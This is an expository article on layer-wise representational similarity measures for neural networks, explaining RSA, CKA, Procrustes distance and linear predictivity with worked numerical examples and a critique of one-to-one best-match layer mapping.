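# Layer-wise representational similarity measures: how RSA, CKA, Procrustes and linear predictivity work, and where one-to-one layer matching fails

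## Comparing two networks layer by layer

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a chain of numerical steps called layers. A representational similarity measure is a formula that compares two layers' responses to the same inputs and returns one number for how similar the responses are. The layers usually belong to different networks, and a brain can replace one of the networks. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) trace such comparisons through cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, and complain that the three fields duplicate each other's work.

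Researchers can also compare two networks by their outputs alone. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys both approaches and explains that outputs are not enough, because two networks can give the same answers while using quite different representations. If the answers differ, the representations must also differ at some earlier layer, unless the last layer alone accounts for the disagreement.

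### Layers, units and activation matrices

Each layer receives a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. Each position in the new list is called a unit. In a plain network, a unit is an artificial neuron. In a convolutional image network, which slides small filters across the picture, a unit is a channel, the output of one filter.

Suppose a researcher shows a network 1,000 images and records how each of the 768 units in one layer responds. The results form the layer's activation matrix, which has 1,000 rows, one per image, and 768 columns, one per unit. If a second network sees the same 1,000 images, its activation matrices also have 1,000 rows, and row 12 belongs to the same image in both networks. But the second network's layer may have 4,096 columns, and even if it has 768, column 12 in one matrix doesn't correspond to column 12 in the other.

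Swapping two units within a layer of a trained network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's output for any input. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) starts from this symmetry. A layer of 96 units has about 10^150 equivalent orderings, and nothing makes two networks that start training from different random weights end up with the same one.

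Two networks may learn the same units but in a different order. Li and colleagues tested this on four image classifiers of the same design, trained on ImageNet photographs from different random starts, with accuracies between 58.6% and 58.9%. They paired each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another network whose responses correlated with it most. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some units had an almost perfect counterpart and others had no single counterpart. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) counted groups of units as matching if they could reproduce each other by linear combination to within a tolerance, and found that almost no single unit or small group had a match, even in layers close to the input. Most later measures therefore compare whole layers.

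### Four changes to a representation

If the order of units is arbitrary, shuffling the columns of an activation matrix X should not change a measure's score. A measure is invariant to a change if the change leaves its score the same. Four kinds of change matter here.

- A permutation reorders the columns: X becomes XP, where P is a permutation matrix.
- A rotation or reflection turns or mirrors the rows rigidly, as points in space: X becomes XQ, where QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Each new unit is a mixture of old ones. Every permutation belongs to this group.
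- A uniform scaling multiplies every entry by the same positive number a: X becomes aX.
- An invertible linear map is any change of the form XA where the square matrix A has an inverse. All the changes above are special cases, but A may also stretch one direction and leave the others alone.

In an invented example, a layer with two units responds to two inputs with (3, 4) and (4, 3). The table shows how each change affects the distance and angle between the two responses.

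| Change | New responses | Distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) and (4, 3) | 1.41 | 16.3° |
| Permutation: swap the units | (4, 3) and (3, 4) | 1.41 | 16.3° |
| Rotation by 90° | (−4, 3) and (−3, 4) | 1.41 | 16.3° |
| Uniform scaling by 2 | (6, 8) and (8, 6) | 2.83 | 16.3° |
| Invertible linear map: first unit times 10 | (30, 4) and (40, 3) | 10.05 | 3.3° |

Adding the same constant vector to every row preserves the distances between rows but changes the angles between them. Many measures first remove this offset by subtracting each column's mean.

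Few people dispute that a similarity measure should ignore permutations of the neurons, but whether it should ignore every invertible linear map is more contentious. The argument for ignoring them all is that the next layer can undo them. If that layer multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W, then replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W gives XAA⁻¹W = XW, so the network's output does not change. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, accept this algebra but argue that a measure should ignore rotation and uniform scaling and register other linear maps, partly because of how networks learn. Gradient descent, the standard training method, makes its fastest progress along the directions in which the inputs vary most (the proof is for linear networks), so stretching a direction changes what a network learns in a given time.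 Rotation has no such effect when the initial random weights favour no direction, because training on rotated activations then gives the same distribution of training runs as training on the originals. The common measures differ in which linear maps they ignore.

### The best-match procedure

A similarity measure compares one layer with one other layer, whereas a network has dozens. The standard way to get from single scores to a comparison of networks is to search. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, write it as a single formula. Let the source network A have activation matrices X₁, X₂ and so on, one per layer, let the target network B have Y₁, Y₂ and so on, and let S be the measure. The match for source layer i is then

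best(i) = argmaxⱼ S(Xᵢ, Yⱼ),

that is, the target layer j with the highest score. As an algorithm:

1. Choose a set of inputs and show all of them to both networks.
2. Record the activations of every layer, and reduce them to one row per input.
3. Compute the score of every layer of A with every layer of B, and enter the results in a score grid, with a row for each layer of A and a column for each layer of B.
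4. Find the highest score in each row. (If the measure is a distance, find the lowest.)
5. Report the layer map, which lists the chosen target for each source layer, along with the scores.

For step 1, Shah and Khosla used 2,552 prompts from a sentence-similarity dataset to compare language models, and 20,000 ImageNet photographs to compare vision models. A vision model and a language model cannot take the same input, so *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) treats an image and its caption as one sample. The vision model gets the image, the language model gets the caption, and their responses go in corresponding rows of the two matrices.

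Step 2 requires choosing how to combine or select activations, because a language model produces a separate list of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word), and a vision transformer produces one for every patch of the image. Shah and Khosla average over tokens or patches. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, keep only the last token because, in the usual design of language model, it is the only position with access to the whole prompt. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) averages tokens for language models but uses a special summary token for vision models, and lists such choices among the factors that affect absolute scores.

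Convolutional layers pose the problem in another form, because each channel responds at every position of the image. The first layer in Li and colleagues' networks has 96 channels on a 55 by 55 grid. Treating every channel at every position as its own unit gives 290,400 columns. Another option is to use one column per channel, so that there are 96 columns and each image contributes 3,025 rows, one per position. This keeps each channel as a single unit, but Klabunde and colleagues note that two networks are then comparable only if their grids have the same height and width, or after resizing one to fit the other.

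Four measures are standard for comparing two layers. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the layers' tables of dissimilarities between inputs. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) makes a similar comparison using inner products between inputs. Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after the best rotation or reflection of one layer onto the other. Linear predictivity is how accurately a fitted linear map predicts one layer's activations from the other's on inputs not used for fitting.

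Here is an invented score grid for a network A with three layers and a network B with four.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.80 | **0.82** | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A2 | 0.62 | **0.84** | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| A3 | 0.45 | **0.78** | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Each layer of A maps to B2, its highest-scoring layer in B, with scores of 0.82 for A1, 0.84 for A2 and 0.78 for A3. No layer of A maps to B1, B3 or B4, although A1 scores 0.80 with B1 and A3 scores 0.76 with B3.

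Shah and Khosla call the result of this procedure a hard one-to-one mapping. Each source layer gets exactly one target, but several source layers can share it, as all three do here. Li and colleagues ran the same search on single units and called it "semi-matching", a term from graph theory. They reserved "matching" for an assignment in which no two units share a partner. The two methods gave most units the same partner. Where they differed, the partner assigned by matching was often much worse. Li and colleagues guessed that one network might have six units for faces and the other only five, which would leave the sixth with a partner almost unrelated to it.

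### What researchers use it for

The simplest use is to compare networks that differ only in their random start, or seed. Layer 5 of one network should match layer 5 of the other, so Kornblith and colleagues could test the measures against a known answer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and counted how often the highest score fell on the corresponding layer. Linear CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%, while the measures based on canonical correlation (an older technique that looks for maximally correlated directions) succeeded between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time. The gap was much smaller on transformers, the design behind current language models, where every measure did reasonably well. Klabunde and colleagues compared several papers with similar tests and found no measure that was consistently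 best. The result is good evidence that best matches can recover a true correspondence between networks with identical architectures, though this is the easy case.

When two networks have different architectures, there is no known correct matching of their layers to check the scores against. Kornblith and colleagues computed score grids for image networks of various depths and concluded that the extra layers of a deeper network in effect sit between the layers of a shallower one. They also compared networks trained on different datasets and found that only the early layers were similar.

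Much of the recent attention has gone to comparisons across modalities, because *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that vision and language models converge on similar representations as they improve. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reports scores for every pair of layers between the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. It measures mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN), the average share of each input's k nearest neighbours that the two representations have in common, with k = 10. The highest score is 0.143, at vision layer 21 and language layer 30, whereas two vision models reach 0.538 on the same measure. Comparing the final layers never gave the maximum. Work on this hypothesis commonly keeps only the highest score in the entire grid, rather than the highest in each row. *What Converges in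 the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) scores 204 pairs of vision and language models this way.

In neuroscience, a brain region takes the place of a layer, and a voxel, the smallest block of tissue measured in a brain scan, takes the place of a unit. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, the usual purpose is to find out which artificial network best captures some perceptual or cognitive process. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews comparisons with language models, including whether larger models resemble brain activity more closely. The grid can also compare two brains. Shah and Khosla compared seven regions of the visual cortex in four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. As in comparisons across seeds, there is a strong expectation about the answer, namely that one person's primary visual area should match another's.

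Layer comparison is also useful to someone who has built a tool on one language model's activations, such as a detector for false statements, and wants to reuse it on another model. They need to know which layers correspond. According to Sudakov and colleagues, most work of this kind pairs layers at about the same relative depth instead of searching for matches, so layer 8 of 16 would go with layer 16 of 32. Some recent methods, including theirs, let each layer draw on several layers of the other network.

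Shah and Khosla, who propose matching all layers jointly, criticize the best-match procedure on four grounds. Its layer map depends on the direction of the comparison, so searching from B to A, which takes the highest score in each column, can give different matches than searching from A to B. It gives a score for each layer but no overall score for the two networks. It works poorly when the networks differ in depth, or when a feature occupies a single layer in one network and several in the other. Finally, it matches each layer independently, so it does not account for the overall structure of the activations and may pick a layer because of noise in that layer's responses.

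## RSA and CKA: comparing patterns of similarity between inputs

Activation matrices from two networks have matching rows but no matching columns, so a researcher can't simply subtract one from the other. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) divide most similarity measures into two families by how they handle this. One family, which includes linear regression, fits a map between the units of the two layers. RSA and CKA belong to the other family and need no map. They replace each layer with a table that has one row and one column per input, and each entry records how similar or different the layer's responses to two inputs are.

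With 1,000 images, a layer of 768 units and a layer of 4,096 units both give a 1,000-by-1,000 table. The entry in row 12, column 40 refers to the same two images in both tables, so a researcher can compare the tables entry by entry without matching units between the layers.

The idea of comparing patterns of similarity comes from psychology. Muttenthaler and colleagues trace it to Shepard and Chipman's 1970 work on "second-order isomorphism", which compares two sets of relations among the same objects instead of comparing the representations of each object directly. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, brought it to neuroscience to solve a practical problem. Testing a computational model against a brain scan seemed to require matching the model's units to voxels, and the same difficulty arose when comparing different kinds of recording, different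 people or different species. Comparing tables of the dissimilarities between inputs avoids the need for this matching.

We can illustrate both measures with two hypothetical networks that see the same four pictures. Layer A, in the first network, has two units, and layer B, in the second, has three.

| Input | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (−3, 1) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| Dog | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1, 0) |
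| Car | (2, −1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Bus | (3, 1) | (1, 0, −1) |

### RSA step by step

RSA takes four steps:

1. Choose a measure of dissimilarity between two responses.
2. Compute it for every pair of inputs in each layer. The result is a dissimilarity table, which the literature calls a representational dissimilarity matrix or RDM.
3. Keep only the entries above the diagonal and write them out as a list. The diagonal compares each input with itself, and the lower half repeats the upper half. For n inputs the list has n(n − 1)/2 entries.
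4. Correlate the two lists.

With squared Euclidean distance (the sum of the squared differences over units), the example gives these lists:

| Pair | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 5 | 4 |
| Cat, car | 29 | 6 |
| Cat, bus | 36 | 6 |
| Dog, car | 16 | 6 |
| Dog, bus | 29 | 6 |
| Car, bus | 5 | 4 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.87. In both layers, the two animals are close together and so are the two vehicles. The correlation is below 1 because layer A places the dog nearer to the car than the cat is to the bus, while in layer B all four animal-vehicle distances are equal.

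*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes RSA as combining an inner function, which compares two responses within a layer, with an outer function, which compares the resulting lists from two layers. Researchers choose different functions for each role.

The usual alternatives for the inner function are Euclidean distance and correlation distance. Correlation distance is 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation between two rows of the activation matrix, taken across units. It ignores the overall strength of a response. If a faint picture evokes the same pattern as a clear one at half the strength, the correlation distance between them is zero, but the Euclidean distance is not. Ignoring strength helps when it varies for uninteresting reasons, such as scan quality, but can mislead when two inputs barely activate the layer. Their responses are then mostly noise, and unrelated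 noise has a correlation near 0 and therefore a distance near 1, so the layer appears to distinguish the inputs clearly.

The inner function also determines which changes to a layer leave the score unchanged because, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, any change that preserves the table also preserves the score. Rotation never changes Euclidean distances, but it can change correlation distances. This is because correlation subtracts each row's mean over units, which removes the component along the direction in which all units rise equally, and rotation can change that component. For example, the responses (3, 4) and (4, 3) from the earlier example of a 90° rotation have a correlation of −1, so their correlation distance is 2. After the rotation they are (−4, 3) and (−3, 4), with a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. The effect is as extreme as possible with two units, but it occurs at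 any width.

For the outer function, most people use Pearson or Spearman correlation. Pearson correlation is highest when one list is a straight-line function of the other. Spearman correlation first replaces each entry with its rank, so only the order of the dissimilarities counts. Squaring every distance preserves the order, so Spearman gives the same score for Euclidean and squared Euclidean distance. Cosine similarity is stricter because adding a constant to every dissimilarity changes it but leaves both correlations the same. In the example, Pearson gives 0.87, Spearman 0.85 and cosine 0.92.

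*Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* uses a typical pairing of correlation distance inside each layer and brain region with Spearman correlation between the tables. The choice of outer function may matter little. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of people looking at scenes, repeated its analysis with Spearman in place of Pearson, and the scores of individual patches of cortex correlated at 0.99 between the two versions. However, this result comes from one dataset, and the comparison kept the inner function fixed.

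The dissimilarities are also not statistically independent. Fifty images yield 1,225 dissimilarities from only 50 responses, so if noise shifts the response to one image, all 49 dissimilarities involving that image shift with it. Diedrichsen et al. (2020) show that ignoring this dependence makes comparisons between models less efficient, and they derive a corrected score that reweights the dissimilarities using the covariance of their errors. Noise also increases distances on average. Researchers can remove this bias by multiplying differences from independent repetitions of the experiment, but this makes the estimates more variable. Both corrections matter more for brain recordings than for artificial networks, which usually give the same response to an input every time.

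### CKA step by step

CKA starts from similarities instead of dissimilarities. In its simplest form, it measures the similarity of two responses by their inner product, which is the sum of their unit-by-unit products. For an activation matrix X, the table of all inner products is the Gram matrix K = XXᵀ, and for Y it is L = YYᵀ.

The next step is centering. Many networks replace negative activations with zero, so their responses share a positive offset. If that offset is large, every inner product is large and positive, and the Gram matrices of any two layers look much the same. Subtracting each unit's mean over the inputs removes the offset. We can also center the Gram matrix K directly by computing HKH, where H = I − 11ᵀ/n, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. Every row and column of HKH sums to zero.

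CKA then compares the centered tables with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)².

Here tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The formula multiplies the two centered tables entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by a constant.

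HSIC grows when someone scales up either layer, so a layer with large activations scores highly against everything. Dividing by each table's HSIC with itself fixes this:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L)/√(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

Normalization greatly affects the accuracy of best-match layer identification. When Kornblith and colleagues matched layers of CIFAR-10 networks using linear HSIC, which lacks CKA's normalization, they identified the right layer only 22.2% of the time, far less often than with linear CKA.

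CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centered Gram matrices, each treated as a long list of numbers. A kernel is a function that assigns a similarity to two responses, and the linear kernel uses their inner product. With the linear kernel, CKA can't fall below 0, and it reaches 1 only if one centered Gram matrix is a multiple of the other. Statisticians had long known this linear version as the RV coefficient.

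The columns in the four-picture example already have means of zero, so the Gram matrices need no further centering:

| Entry | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat with itself | 10 | 2 |
| Dog with itself | 5 | 2 |
| Car with itself | 5 | 2 |
| Bus with itself | 10 | 2 |
| Cat, dog | 5 | 0 |
| Cat, car | −7 | −1 |
| Cat, bus | −8 | −1 |
| Dog, car | −3 | −1 |
| Dog, bus | −7 | −1 |
| Car, bus | 5 | 0 |

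The products of the diagonal entries sum to 60. The products of the entries above the diagonal sum to 25, and the same products appear below it, so the total is 60 + 2 · 25 = 110. The squared entries sum to 692 for layer A and 24 for layer B, so CKA is 110/√(692 · 24) = 0.85.

### The same score from the units

Linear CKA has a second formula that never mentions pairs of inputs. Write ‖M‖ for the Frobenius norm of a matrix M, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For centered X and Y,

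CKA = ‖XᵀY‖²/(‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

To see that the two formulas agree, use the fact that a trace stays the same when the last factor in a product moves to the front. For the numerator,

tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖XᵀY‖².

The same step gives tr(XXᵀXXᵀ) = tr(XᵀXXᵀX) = ‖XᵀX‖², and likewise for Y. The factors of (n − 1)² cancel. In the example, XᵀY has rows (10, −1, −1) and (0, 2, −2), and the squares of its entries again sum to 110.

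Each entry of XᵀY is proportional to the covariance between a unit of one layer and a unit of the other, so the numerator adds up the squared covariances of all such pairs. If both layers have a single unit, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two units.

The second formula also takes less computation when there are more inputs than units. For 20,000 images and layers of 768 and 4,096 units, each Gram matrix has 400 million entries, while XᵀY has about 3 million. Using the Gram matrices takes less computation when a researcher treats every position of a convolutional layer as a separate unit. With 1,000 images, each Gram matrix has a million entries, while XᵀX for a layer of 290,400 units has 84 billion.

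Williams and coauthors (2024) interpret CKA in terms of decoding, which means reading information out of a layer with a linear function. Let z be a list of random target values, one per input, drawn independently with mean zero and equal variance. If we train a linear readout from each layer to predict z, with a very heavy penalty on large weights, the two sets of predictions are proportional to XXᵀz and YYᵀz. Their average inner product over many random draws of z is proportional to tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), the numerator of CKA. A high score therefore means that readouts trained on the same random targets tend to make similar predictions, at least when their weights are penalized this heavily.

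### Why high-variance directions dominate

Principal component analysis re-describes a layer by new axes, ordered by how much the responses vary along them. Let uᵢ be the list of the inputs' positions along axis i of layer X, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the sum of the squared positions before scaling, which is proportional to the variance along that axis. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for Y. Kornblith and colleagues show that

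CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)²/(√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ²).

The term (uᵢ · vⱼ)² measures how similarly component i of one layer and component j of the other order the inputs. The weight λᵢμⱼ is the product of the two components' variances. If one component has ten times the standard deviation of another in both layers, its variance is 100 times as large, and a match on it counts 10,000 times as much.

In the four-picture example, the columns are already the principal components, with λ = 26 and 4 for layer A and μ = 4, 2 and 2 for layer B. The first components of the two layers, which separate animals from vehicles, contribute 100 of the 110 in the numerator. Summing the squared matches without the weights and dividing by the number of layer A's components gives a form of canonical correlation, which equals 1 here. Three uncorrelated centered columns can reproduce any centered column on four inputs, so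 layer B matches both of layer A's components perfectly regardless of what either network learned.

Weighting avoids that problem, but it can also make CKA high when much of each layer's variance is unrelated to the other layer. Suppose two layers agree perfectly on one component with λ = 100, and each also has 50 components with λ = 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other layer. Those 50 components make up a third of each layer's variance, yet CKA is 100²/(100² + 50) = 0.995. RSA on squared Euclidean distances has a similar bias, because a squared distance is a sum over components and the largest components contribute most of it.

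Kornblith and colleagues regard the weighting as an advantage because networks trained from different random starts agree on their large components. They looked at how the Gram matrices of two such networks act on each component. In the 64-unit layer just before the classifier, the networks agreed on about ten directions, the same as the number of classes in CIFAR-10. This supports giving large components more weight, but not this particular weighting, and they leave open whether another would suit some purposes better. They also describe a family of alternatives in which each component's weight is λ/(λ + κ). Setting κ = 0 treats all components equally and gives canonical correlation, while a very large κ gives linear CKA after normalization. They decided against using this family for comparisons because someone would have to choose κ, and the meaning of the score would depend on the choice.

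### From distances to Gram matrices and back

RSA on squared distances and linear CKA start from different tables, but either table determines the other. Expanding the squared distance between two responses xᵢ and xⱼ gives

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = xᵢ · xᵢ + xⱼ · xⱼ − 2xᵢ · xⱼ,

or, in terms of the tables, Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. For the cat and the car in layer A this is 10 + 5 + 14 = 29, as in the list of distances. Centering doesn't affect the result, since it leaves distances unchanged.

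To go the other way, write the equation for the whole table as D = k1ᵀ + 1kᵀ − 2K, where k is the column of diagonal entries of K. Now multiply by H on both sides. Since H1 = 0, the first two terms vanish and

HKH = −½HDH.

To convert each squared distance into an entry in the Gram matrix, we subtract its row mean and its column mean, add the mean of the whole table, and multiply by −½. For the cat and the car, this gives −½(29 − 17.5 − 12.5 + 15) = −7.

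Williams (2025) shows in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* that centering the tables of squared distances in this way and comparing them by cosine gives exactly linear CKA, because the factor of −½ appears in both tables and cancels. Similar results had appeared in mathematics, but Williams thinks neuroscientists and machine learning researchers had mostly overlooked the connection to their own measures.

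RSA as people usually run it still gives different numbers from CKA, because it doesn't center the rows and columns. Pearson correlation subtracts only a single mean from the entire list. RSA also drops the diagonal, which is zero in a table of distances. In a centered table the diagonal is not zero, and it measures how far the response to each input is from the average response.

An example with three inputs shows how much this can matter. Suppose layers A and B each have one unit, and the unit's responses to the three inputs are 0, 0 and 1 in layer A and −1, 1 and 0 in layer B. The squared distances for the pairs (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3) are then 0, 1 and 1 in layer A and 4, 1 and 1 in layer B.

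| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0 |
| RSA, squared distances, cosine | 0.33 |
| RSA, squared distances, Pearson | −1 |

CKA is 0 because the two units are uncorrelated. Pearson correlation is −1 because the pair with the smallest distance in layer A has the largest in layer B. The cosine is positive because distances are never negative. Williams notes that for three points in the plane, this uncentered score can't go below a third. He suggests it may be reasonable to want unrelated layers to score zero, which favours centering, but he leaves a full analysis to later work.

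Real data with many inputs are less extreme. In the scene-viewing study, CKA and RSA scores for patches of cortex correlated at 0.91. CKA gave higher scores than RSA to the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a region on the side of the brain that responds to objects, and lower scores to early visual areas. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* attributes these differences to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

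### The RBF kernel and its bandwidth

The inner product isn't the only possible kernel. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel defines the similarity of two responses as

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/(2σ²)).

Identical responses have a similarity of 1. The similarity falls towards 0 as the distance between responses grows, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly. After filling in the tables K and L with this formula, the researcher centers them, computes HSIC and normalizes it as before. The shortcut through XᵀY no longer works, because it requires the entries to be inner products.

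Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs in each layer, so that scaling a layer also scales σ and the score stays the same. At a fraction of 0.2, two inputs at the median distance have a similarity of about 0.000004, so only close neighbours affect the result. At 0.4 their similarity is 0.04, and at 0.8 it is 0.46. For a very large σ, the kernel is approximately 1 − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/(2σ²). Centering removes the 1 and turns the squared distances into inner products, so RBF CKA approaches linear CKA.

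Williams connects this version to RSA too. The RBF kernel k corresponds to a squared distance of 2 − 2k, which rises with the ordinary distance at first and then levels off at 2. RBF CKA is therefore equivalent to centered RSA on these squared distances. Neuroscientists had separately proposed a similar transformation to emphasize which inputs are neighbours and play down exactly how far apart the others are.

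Kornblith and colleagues report that the linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they mainly used the linear one. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the RBF kernel identified the right layer 80.6% of the time at a fraction of 0.2, 99.1% at 0.4 and 99.3% at 0.8. In their test on transformers, the gap between the kernels depended on where activations were recorded. They trained ten English-to-German translation models from different random starts and compared the 12 sublayers of each encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. For activations recorded after the residual connection, where a sublayer's output is added to its input, linear CKA identified the right sublayer 73.6% of the time and RBF CKA at 0.4 did so 98.1% of the time. For activations recorded in the same sublayers just after a step that rescales each unit, the figures were 95.6% and 96.5%. These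 results are some reason to try both kernels when using CKA to match transformer layers.

### What a table of distances leaves out

Linear CKA, RBF CKA and RSA on Euclidean distances all depend only on the distances between a layer's responses to different inputs. Those distances determine the responses up to rotation, reflection and a shift of the whole set, so they contain no information about which units produced them. For example, if each unit in a layer responds to one kind of object, rotating the responses can make every unit respond to a mixture of kinds without changing any of the distances.

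Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, tested whether this matters for trained networks. They trained small convolutional networks to recognize handwritten digits. For some networks, they added a term to the training objective that pulled units preferring the same digit towards similar responses. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. Over 20 random starts per condition, the average RSA score relative to the baseline was 0.958 for ordinary networks and 0.961 for the altered ones, and CKA was 0.976 for both. They also used a measure that treats each unit as a point, located by its responses to the inputs, and compares the shapes of the resulting sets of points. It was 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.502 for the altered ones. The altered networks also relied on pathways more specific to each digit, and their accuracy on heavily blurred images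 was 28.2%, against 31.8% for the ordinary ones.

The unchanged scores are expected from the algebra. The experiment also shows that networks can differ in this way while doing the task equally well, and that the difference can affect how they handle unfamiliar images, though the effect on blurred digits was small.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that such freedom shrinks as tasks get harder. They consider two networks of similar design whose task uses every unit. They prove that if a linear map with an offset carries one network's responses exactly onto the other's in two adjacent layers, then the units in the earlier layer must correspond one to one, up to scaling. For layers of equal width, a linear CKA of 1 implies that such a map exists, so under these conditions perfect scores in both layers would also imply a one-to-one match between units in the earlier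 layer. They also prove approximate versions for maps that are slightly off. The result is compatible with what Bertram and colleagues found, because digit recognition is an easy task that leaves a network much more freedom.

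## Procrustes distance and linear predictivity: fitting one layer to another

RSA and CKA return a score without showing how to turn one layer's responses into another's. The second family of measures fits a map that does this. Take a source layer with activation matrix X and a target layer with activation matrix Y, both with centered columns. The researcher looks for the matrix M, within some permitted set, that minimizes

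‖Y − XM‖²,

and the score depends on how much error remains.

The measures differ in which matrices M they allow. The strictest allows only matrices that reorder the units of X. Procrustes distance allows any rotation or reflection, and linear predictivity allows any linear map. Each set of matrices contains the one before it, so the smallest achievable error cannot increase from one measure to the next.

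The four-picture example shows the effect, with layer A as the source and layer B as the target. We first scale each layer so that its squared entries sum to 1, which means that predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1. Layer A has two units and layer B has three, so for the first two rows we give layer A a third unit that always responds with 0.

| Permitted map | Smallest squared error |
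|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.45 |
| Rotation or reflection | 0.33 |
| Any linear map | 0.26 |

Finding the best permutation is a linear assignment problem, which known algorithms solve in time proportional to the cube of the number of units. Trying every permutation would be infeasible for a layer of realistic width. Klabunde and colleagues list the resulting measure as both permutation Procrustes and one-to-one matching distance. It requires layers of equal width. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) removes this restriction by letting a unit divide its match among several units in the other layer.

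### Solving the Procrustes problem

Procrustes distance is the smallest value of ‖Y − XQ‖ over all matrices Q with QᵀQ = I. Rotating X doesn't change its norm, so expanding the square gives

‖Y − XQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY).

Only the last term depends on Q, and we want it to be as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal. The diagonal entries of S are the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, none of them negative. Moving factors around inside the trace gives

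tr(QᵀUSVᵀ) = tr(SVᵀQᵀU) = Σᵢ σᵢzᵢᵢ,

where zᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of Z = VᵀQᵀU. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and no entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1. The sum is therefore largest when every zᵢᵢ equals 1. That makes Z the identity, and so

Q = UVᵀ.

The maximum is the sum of the singular values, which mathematicians call the nuclear norm and write ‖XᵀY‖∗. The distance is then

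d(X, Y)² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗.

Schönemann published the solution in 1966. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, rotate Y onto X instead, for which the answer is the transpose, VUᵀ. (Their lemma prints UVᵀ, but the proof below it has the right order.)

In the four-picture example, XᵀY has rows (10, −1, −1) and (0, 2, −2). Its singular values are √102 = 10.10 and √8 = 2.83, which sum to 12.93. The squared entries of the two layers sum to 30 and 8, so the squared distance is 30 + 8 − 2 · 12.93 = 12.14.

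The best rotation is not always unique. *Quotient Dynamics, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Positive Quadratic Networks* (2026) proves that it is unique if XᵀY has an inverse. Because of the extra zero unit in layer A, XᵀY has no inverse here, so more than one rotation fits layer A to layer B equally well, and all of them give the same distance.

### Centering, scaling and unequal widths

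A rotation can't shift or rescale a layer, so any difference in offset or overall size counts as error unless the researcher removes it first. Centering removes the offset. Differences in size are a particular problem when searching for the best-matching layer. If ‖X‖² = 30, a copy of X with every activation tripled is at a squared distance of 120, while a dead layer that always outputs 0 is at a squared distance of only 30, so the search would choose the dead layer over the copy.

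*The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (2022), which uses the measure to compare networks trained by different methods, therefore centers each matrix and divides it by its Frobenius norm. The squared distance then lies between 0 and 2, and halving it gives a score between 0 and 1. Williams and colleagues prefer an angle:

θ(X, Y) = arccos(‖XᵀY‖∗/(‖X‖ · ‖Y‖)).

For layers A and B, the fraction is 12.93/√(30 · 8) = 0.83, the angle θ is 33.4° and the halved squared distance is 1 − 0.83 = 0.17. The halved squared distance equals 1 − cos θ, which increases with θ, so both measures rank target layers in the same order and give the same best match.

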